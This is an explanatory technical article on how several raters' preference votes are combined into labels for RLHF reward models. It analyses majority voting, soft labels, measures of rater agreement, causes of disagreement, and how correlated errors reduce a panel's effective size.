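# Majority Voting, Rater Disagreement and Reward Learning

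## How do several raters' votes become a training label for a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach the language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Since the language model is trained to get high scores, a distortion in what the reward model learned from people can pass into the finished system.

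Often several people judge the same answers, and someone has to decide how to combine their judgements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step and observes that technical reports often justify such design choices only partly or not at all. Methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, still include this step.

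*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Answer A says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference, while answer B discusses factors to consider in 356 words. A prompt with two candidate answers is a comparison, or pair, and the people who judge it, usually three to five of them, are its panel. If two members of a three-person panel prefer A and one prefers B, A's vote share (the fraction of the panel that prefers it) is two thirds.

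### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Most reward models rest on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Under it every answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.43), or about 70%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 3 is high or low only compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

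To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then feed it many comparisons in which one answer bears the label "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjust it to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome. If the model scores A 0.85 above B and the label is A, the loss is 0.36. If the label is B, the loss is 1.21. Each training step pushes the scores towards the label with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.30 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

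The formula takes one winner and one loser, so using three votes requires either a rule that reduces them to a single winner and loser or a change to the formula.

### Rules for using the votes

The cheapest rule is to ask only one person. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the earlier HelpSteer dataset had one rater for each answer. In each of the 128,287 comparisons in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, the person who wrote the prompt is the only judge of the two replies. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) says that each comparison in large-scale RLHF typically appears only once. With a single rater, the label for the necklace pair would depend on which of the three raters happened to get the task. It would be A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, and the record would show no disagreement in either case.

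When several raters judge a pair, standard practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, is to take the majority vote as the label, called the majority label. The necklace pair enters training with A as the chosen answer, just as it would after a 3–0 vote, and the dissenting vote is dropped. A panel of four can split 2–2, and then majority voting needs another rule to break the tie. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions a weighted vote, in which raters with a higher estimated reliability count for more.

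Developers who want to keep the dissent can enter every vote as its own training example. The necklace pair then appears three times, twice with A as the winner and once with B. They can also use a soft label, a training target that is a probability in place of a single winner. The usual choice is the vote share, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compute it by coding each vote as 1 or 0 and taking the average. In the Bradley-Terry loss the vote share s then weights the two possible outcomes:

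loss = −[s · log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − s) · log σ(r_B − r_A)]

For the necklace pair, this loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of two thirds, which requires a score difference of 0.69. As Fang and colleagues point out, a Bradley-Terry reward model can represent disagreement among raters only as a smaller gap between the scores.

If a comparison has three votes and each is a separate training example, their losses add up to exactly three times the soft-label loss, so the same prediction minimises both. But separate examples give more weight to comparisons with more votes, so one with five votes counts five thirds as much as one with three. Drawing a single vote at random gives the soft-label loss on average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show this in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) for a procedure that draws a new vote for each item at the start of every pass through the data.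 When a dataset has one rater per pair, the vote is drawn only once, so the model can learn the vote share only by generalising from many similar comparisons.

Developers must also decide how to handle ties. Only some rating forms allow them. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with an eight-point scale that forces a choice. With soft labels, a tie can count as half a vote for each answer. *Arena 140K* codes a tie as 0.5, though it codes "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Kaufmann and colleagues drop ties, though they acknowledge that a tie is a sign of a small difference between the answers. Some developers also drop comparisons on which the raters disagreed too much.

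All these rules give a vote for A the same weight whether the rater finds A far better than B or only slightly better. Raters may therefore be unanimous with only slight preferences, or divided with strong ones on both sides. Raters are often asked how much better they find one answer, which is called preference strength, but Lambert reports that developers most often reduce the reply to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that the reward model had to separate the two answers' scores by more when the preference was strong. They removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

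In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This has a similar effect to showing the model the clear-cut pairs more often. The reward model trained with this scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5.

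### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Research on disagreement repeatedly uses two datasets with several raters per comparison, which record disagreement differently. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 comparisons, which cover 5,323 prompts. The 227 raters differed in expertise. For each comparison, they directly recorded which answer they preferred or declared a tie, and said whether the preferred answer was significantly or slightly better. They also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and explained their choices.

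NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 began with scores, which raters gave each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Three people rated each item, and two more joined if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per item. A developer who enters every vote as a separate training example therefore gives extra weight to the items on which the first three raters disagreed most.

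Zhang and colleagues turn these scores into votes by subtracting one answer's helpfulness score from the other's. A difference of 1 counts as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. This conversion loses some preferences. NVIDIA also had raters compare the two answers directly, and Wang and colleagues found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent favourite.

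NVIDIA and its data vendor filtered out much of the disagreement among raters before HelpSteer2 was first released. The vendor removed ratings by people it deemed untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA kept the three ratings from each panel that agreed most, so helpfulness scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 became 0, 0 and 0. It then removed every comparison in which the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, filtering removed roughly half of the ratings and left 10,681 comparisons. In the *HelpSteer2* paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can come from individual preference as well as from misunderstanding, and they present the 2-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and limiting noise. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings for about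 12,000 comparisons, with the high-disagreement samples restored.

Wang and colleagues filtered the direct comparisons more strictly. Raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to choose zero. The team took the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the pair if those votes differed by more than two points, which removed 10%. They then averaged the three votes, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero.

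No 2–1 vote can pass both tests. Two votes of 1 and one of −1 average a third, which rounds to zero, and any stronger split exceeds the permitted spread. The reward model was therefore trained only on pairs where all three retained votes favored the same option. Majority rule would also have picked a winner for the divided pairs. A fourth or fifth rater may have disagreed, but the first step of the procedure had removed that vote.

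### What a 2–1 vote can mean

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar filter for a later dataset, on the grounds that wide disagreement suggests that the task was overly subjective or that raters missed something important. The votes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and for the necklace pair there are at least three possible explanations.

Raters may split because they all find the two answers nearly equal, and passing influences decide each vote. If the true score difference is 0.85, each rater picks A with probability 0.7, and a panel of three splits 2–1 in A's favour 44% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3).

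The raters may instead have no hesitation but belong to subgroups with different, stable preferences. Suppose 70% of people always prefer the short answer, A, and 30% always prefer the long one. A panel of three drawn at random from this population also splits 2–1 in favour of A 44% of the time.

The vote for B may instead be an error. Everyone would prefer A on reflection, but one rater skimmed the answers or pressed the wrong button. Votes that do not reflect the rater's own considered preference are called label noise. If 30% of votes are errors of this kind, the chance that exactly one of three raters votes for B is again 44%. If 10% are, the chance is 24%.

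A bigger panel would not show which of the three explanations is right, because with the 30% error rate, a thousand votes on this pair would split near 700 to 300 under all of them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about whole datasets. Without the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences yield the same vote shares, so the true mixture cannot be identified even from unlimited data of this kind.

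Yet the right label depends on why the raters disagreed. If the dissenting vote was a mistake, the label should be A. If the pair was close, a target near 0.7 describes each rater well. If the raters form subgroups, 0.7 describes the population but no individual rater. Coyne adds that the purpose of the exercise also matters. A single winner is defensible when raters stand in for the designers or report on a matter of fact, because their disagreement can then be treated as noise. When the aim is to learn a community's standards, a percentage is better because it records how opinion is divided. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to differing preferences rather than error.

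Telling the explanations apart requires information beyond the single pair, especially who cast each vote and how the same people voted on other pairs. Three families of statistical model use this information. A latent-class model assumes that each comparison has an unobserved true label and that each rater has error rates. The Dawid-Skene model is the standard example, and *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses its estimated probability for the true label as a soft label. An item-response model treats a vote as depending on a continuous property of the comparison, such as how far apart the answers are, and on properties of the rater, such as how sharply the rater's votes respond to that difference. A rater mixture model assumes that raters fall into unobserved groups, each with its own preferences.

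The term "latent class" can cause confusion because both the Dawid-Skene model and the rater mixture contain an unobserved category. The Dawid-Skene model classifies comparisons by whether A or B is truly better, so a rater who departs from the true label has made a mistake. A rater mixture classifies raters, and the same dissenter may be voting accurately for what another group wants. It helps to reserve "latent-class model" for models that classify comparisons and to call those that classify raters "rater mixture models".

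## How often do raters disagree, and how much of it is error?

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. These make up over a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and over 60% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figures include the contested pairs that NVIDIA left out of its first release.

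These percentages depend on panel size. If every rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability 0.9, a panel of three splits 27% of the time, a panel of four 34% and a panel of five 41%. MultiPref had four raters per pair and HelpSteer2 usually had three, so panel size may explain part of the gap between 39% and 24%.

How ties are counted can matter even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas produced by AI systems. Two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, only one rater declared a tie. The disagreement rate is therefore 56% if these cases count as disagreements and 10% if they don't.

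### Kappa and chance agreement

Two people who choose between A and B by flipping coins still agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each chose A at the same rate but ignored the content of the items. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If both choose A half the time, p_e is 0.5, and agreement on 70% of items gives a kappa of 0.4.

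Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

Zhang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which accounts for how far apart two votes are. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average squared distance between two raters' votes and D_e is the average expected by chance. On a scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", with a tie in the middle, opposite extremes are four steps apart, so they count 16 times as much as votes one step apart. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means the average squared distance was still 73% of the chance level in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

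Filtering out large disagreements can make agreement look much better. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two raters judge each of 720 pairs from a dataset released by Anthropic. Weighted kappa was 0.43 on all pairs and rose to 0.72 after they dropped the 13% on which the raters were three or four steps apart. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality, but dropping the largest disagreements would raise kappa even if every vote were random.

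### Ten causes of disagreement

A low kappa could come from close pairs, subgroups with different preferences or careless votes. To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs and coded the likely causes by hand. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
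|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal against compliance | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The necklace pair is their example of verbosity. An example of an underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which asks the AI to act as database software. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other shows the command line that a user would see. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

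Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this analysis as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25%. The coding doesn't support that estimate, because the "errors" category covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts. A disagreement over such a fault is label noise if a rater overlooked it, but not if the raters saw it and disagreed about how much it matters. The coding scheme also has no category for raters who skim the answers or press the wrong button. If a rater did this on a pair of answers that differed in length, a coder could easily attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

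The samples are also small. Nearly all the percentages fit a sample of 50 pairs, in which 14% is seven pairs and 24% is twelve. If so, the 95% confidence intervals for the error rates would be about 7% to 26% in MultiPref and 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2, so the difference between the datasets could be due to chance. Kappa for the coders' agreement on the exact set of causes assigned to each pair was only 0.59 and 0.58.

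A larger sample would narrow these intervals, but it wouldn't establish why raters voted as they did. Two answers to the same prompt often differ in length whether or not raters disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues coded only diverging pairs. To show that length drives disagreement, they would also need to code pairs on which raters agreed and check whether length differences are rarer there. Their work is good evidence that diverging pairs usually offer sensible grounds for disagreement, but much weaker evidence that raters voted on those grounds.

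### Asking the same rater twice

Asking the same person again tests a vote's reliability more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. That difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. The other 32% of comparisons included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

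Even so, instability of this size could produce many split panels. Suppose all raters have the same preference and each votes for the preferred answer 80% of the time. A rater who judges the pair twice then makes the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A panel of three such raters splits 48% of the time and a panel of four 59%, which is more than the divergence Zhang and colleagues observed. A high rate of disagreement therefore does not prove that raters have lasting differences in taste.

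Instability isn't proof of error either. A person who finds two answers almost equal may read both attentively on two occasions and choose differently. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), twenty graduate students judged pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. A score for conflict between the two orders was 0.145 when the answers clearly differed in quality and 0.332 when the differences were subtle. Different students judged each order, so the score mixes individual inconsistency with disagreement between people.

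Dsouza and Kovatchev come closer to separating the two. Their 33 raters judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between the two answers or said they had no preference. A rater's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Two different raters who compared the answers directly matched 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Raters agreed with themselves only a little more than with others, though the change of format may have caused some of the inconsistency.

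The two formats also produced different sets of contested items, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence that fixed features of a pair, such as an ambiguous prompt, don't cause most disagreement, because if they did, the same items should often be contested in both formats. The evidence is weaker than the low overlap suggests, because with only two raters per item, even a divisive pair will often show agreement by chance.

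### Psychiatrists with different standards

Experts with shared training might agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists scored eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of potential harm, on five-point scales. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

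The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_residual)

V_raters is the variance due to some raters being more lenient than others. V_residual is the remaining variance, which includes raters' different reactions to particular answers as well as error. The pooled ICC was 0.269, so differences between the answers explained only 27% of the variance. An ICC below 0.40 counts as poor under a common guideline. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICC to 0.525, which counts as fair.

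Jafari and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form as weighted kappa, 1 − D_o/D_e, but works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.147 overall. For "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of AI, it was −0.203, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have if all their ratings had been shuffled at random.

The ratings and interviews suggest why. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while another's scores averaged 3.8. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the AI reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call such disagreement principled, and they have a strong case here, because more careful rating wouldn't remove it and an average of the two scores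 would represent neither psychiatrist's standard.

The case is weaker for the rest of the disagreement. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how much each one's ratings would have changed on a second reading. They also explained their ratings only afterwards. Jafari and colleagues argue that the strict psychiatrist had a coherent outlook, seeing the answers as both less adequate and more harmful. But their paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale, and in another that higher scores on the harm scales mean more harm. If the first description is right, this psychiatrist found the answers less harmful than the other psychiatrists did.

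Raters who agree little on ratings can also agree more on comparisons. If one psychiatrist scores every answer two points lower than a colleague, both the ICC and alpha fall, but the two would still prefer the same answer in every pair. A constant gap like this can by itself make alpha negative. Comparisons would remove differences in leniency but not real disagreements about what a good answer contains.

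### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, have the opposite worry and argue that some votes reflect no stable preference. They draw on survey research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

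They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person formed one on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general.

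*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of these prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have similar averages. Treating all raters alike could therefore bias the result as well as add noise to it.

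The filter may remove discerning or permissive raters along with unreliable ones, which could also help explain the 13-point gap. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistent. But the scores within a theme belong to different prompts, which Li and colleagues designed to vary in harmfulness. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from dangerous ones can therefore get a high ratio, while one who scores everything about self-harm near 90 gets a low one.

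Better evidence of instability comes from three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to their appendix, 17 labels changed when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 is 11.3%. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%. That is close to the published figure, but it would include changes caused by removing the more consistent raters.

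Some labels would probably change whichever raters were removed, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. If 60% of people would score a prompt above 50, two randomly drawn panels of five reach opposite majorities 43% of the time. Repeating the draws many times, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, can reduce this effect, but they don't report how many labels change when half the raters are removed at random. Without that comparison, the result shows that labels on borderline prompts depend on who is asked, but not that the original labels were wrong.

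Jafari and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreement between experts, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some of what developers preserve may not be preference at all. Both can be right, because the first study looks at differences between people and the second at each person's consistency. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency while disagreeing with a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A psychiatrist may also have a principled standard but apply it unevenly. To measure both effects, a study would need several people to judge the same comparisons and each of them to judge some comparisons again.

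### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Raters can also split because a comparison makes them choose between two answers that they would all accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead showed 20 Malaysian participants three AI answers to each prompt and let them accept as many as they liked. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that a rule that keeps a single winner hides answers that are valid from different cultural or historical points of view. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

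The 79% sounds like a discovery about these prompts, but the overall acceptance rate is enough to predict it. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 64.9%. Suppose that every judgement were an independent draw with this probability, regardless of the prompt, the answer or the participant. An answer would then win at least two of three votes with probability

3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717

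Applying the same formula to the three answers, with 0.717 in place of 0.649, gives an 80.5% probability that at least two of them win a majority. That is about 86 prompts, compared with the 85 observed. Under the same assumption, participants would accept more than one answer 71.7% of the time, and they did so 70.1% of the time. At least two answers would be unanimously accepted on 18.3% of prompts, compared with 21.5% observed, a difference of about three prompts.

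This doesn't mean that the participants answered at random, since people who carefully judge a set of mostly decent answers may also accept about 65% of them. The practical point also still holds, because choosing one winner does discard answers that most of the panel accepted. But the 79% gives no evidence beyond the acceptance rate that the votes reflect different points of view, because it would be just as high if participants were easy to please.

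Chua and colleagues find evidence for different points of view in the participants' written reasons. On a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and the reasons mention its balance and realistic options. So an answer that a single-winner rule discards can have thoughtful support, though a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens. Acceptance also differs from preference. Participants who accept both 1957 and 1963 may still all prefer the same one, and then the majority label would record their preference correctly.

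## What does a majority vote discard, and how does that change the learned reward?

A majority label leaves out the margin of the vote. Majority labels therefore agree with one another more often than individual votes do, and a reward model trained on them overestimates how much people agree.

Suppose each rater votes for A with probability p, independently of the others, whether because all raters waver or because a share p of the population always prefers A. A wins a panel of three with three votes, which has probability p³, or with exactly two, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these give

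P(A wins a panel of three) = 3p² − 2p³

In a panel of five, A needs at least three votes, and the same reasoning gives

P(A wins a panel of five) = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

The table compares these probabilities with the true share. Its last three columns give the log-odds of each probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the score difference at which a Bradley-Terry model predicts that probability.

| True share for A | Majority of three | Majority of five | Score gap, single votes | Score gap, majority of three | Score gap, majority of five |
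|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

With panels of three, majority labels inflate the score difference about 1.5-fold for shares between 60% and 80%. With panels of five, the inflation is 1.9-fold at 60% and 2-fold at 80%. The inflation is somewhat larger for more lopsided pairs, and it grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters. Near an even split, it reaches 2.5-fold for nine raters and 5-fold for 39. Adding raters can therefore make the majority label more reliable while making the scores less calibrated.

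Soft labels, which record the share of votes for A, avoid this bias. With a panel of three, that share can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, but if 70% of people prefer A, it averages 0.7 over many panels.

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns from many similar comparisons, because the same pair rarely appears twice in the training data. If the model could fit one comparison in isolation, a label of A would push the score difference up without limit, since the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

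### What inflated scores do to the language model

Developers usually train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution to this problem when the language model can take on any distribution over answers:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × score)

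Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β(r_A − r_B)), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. When β is high, a modest change in the score difference can therefore have a large effect on those odds.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer the short answer, A, in the necklace pair, and that a language model starts by giving A and B equally often and never gives anything else. With β = 1, a reward model trained on single votes leads it to give A 70% of the time. With no change in people's opinions, majority labels from panels of three raise this to 78%, and panels of five raise it to 84%. With β = 5, the language model gives B about once in 70 answers with single votes, once in 630 with panels of three, and once in 3,600 with panels of five.

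The problem may be less serious than it looks. Multiplying every score by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.5, so a developer who tunes β by looking at the resulting answers would cancel most of a uniform inflation. But tuning can't fix inflation that differs between comparisons. A 70–30 split of opinion, for example, produces a score difference of 0.85 for pairs judged by one rater and 1.64 for pairs judged by five. Tuning β also doesn't help anyone who reads the scores as predictions of how many people will agree. After training on majorities of five, the reward model predicts 94% agreement when the real figure is 80%.

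### The Condorcet jury theorem

Discarding the minority's votes helps if those votes are mistakes. If raters err independently on 10% of comparisons, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it, independently of the other voters. Then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three raters, 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine.

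All of these conditions can fail when people compare AI answers. The first is that one option is correct regardless of what the voters think. This holds when raters judge which of two answers gives the right date for a battle, but not for the necklace pair if raters simply have different tastes. When 30% of a population prefers B, B wins a panel of three 21.6% of the time and a panel of five 16.3% of the time. Those labels are wrong if the votes for B are errors, but if B's supporters form a subgroup with stable preferences, the label shows which group happened to have more members on the panel.

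The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate when raters are wrong more often than right. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error might mislead 60% of raters. A single rater would then pick the better answer 40% of the time, a panel of three 35.2%, and a panel of five 31.7%.

Keeping raters from talking to one another is not enough to make their votes independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common causes such as shared evidence or ways of thinking can also correlate votes. Raters on a panel read the same two answers and usually the same instructions, so an answer that fools one of them is more likely to fool the others.

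As a result, the conditions conflict. Raters may well be right more than half the time across a whole dataset, but their errors are correlated because they cluster on the misleading comparisons. Within a single comparison, the votes may be independent, but on some comparisons most raters will be wrong.

For example, suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. A single rater is right 78% of the time overall. If errors were independent across the dataset, a majority of three would be right 87.6% of the time and a majority of five 92.6%. The actual figures are only 82.1% and 82.6%, because the errors are concentrated on the misleading comparisons. Accuracy drops to 82.3% with seven raters and falls towards 80% as the panel grows. A very large panel is almost always right on the ordinary comparisons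 and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

### How correlated errors shrink a panel

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as an effective panel size:

effective size = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance v, the average of k votes has variance v/k when the votes are independent and (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ] when they are correlated. The effective size is the number of independent votes whose average would have the second variance. It equals k when φ is 0 and falls to 1 when φ is 1, because all the raters then make the same errors. In the example above, φ is 0.34, so three raters are worth 1.8 independent ones and five are worth 2.1.

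Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to AI models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model, which was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

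Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Adding more models with the same correlation wouldn't help much, because the effective size can't exceed 1/φ, which is 2.6 here. Giving more weight to the more accurate models closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and simulated accuracy.

Kohli argues that shared difficulty explains little of this correlation. When he shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how difficult an item is for AI models. Most models could get a sentence pair wrong even if it is obvious to people, and Kohli's method would count the resulting correlation as unexplained by difficulty.

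The same problem arises when AI models compare answers. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten such judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. On one set of 100 pairs, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. A test that counted each pair once gave 1.52, below the threshold.

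Effective size also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used three sets of items like Kohli's. For matching a single correct label, their 32 AI judges were worth about two independent votes. For estimating how human opinion was divided, the judges' vote shares were as accurate as those of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the set.

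These figures don't carry over directly to human raters, whose errors may be more or less correlated than those of AI models. If φ were 0.1, three people would be equivalent to 2.5 independent raters and five to 3.6. If φ were 0.4, the figures would be 1.7 and 1.9, so the two extra raters would add very little. Measuring φ for people requires a reference answer from outside the panel, because comparing raters with their own majority would miss any error that most of them share.

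### Training on all votes or on majority labels

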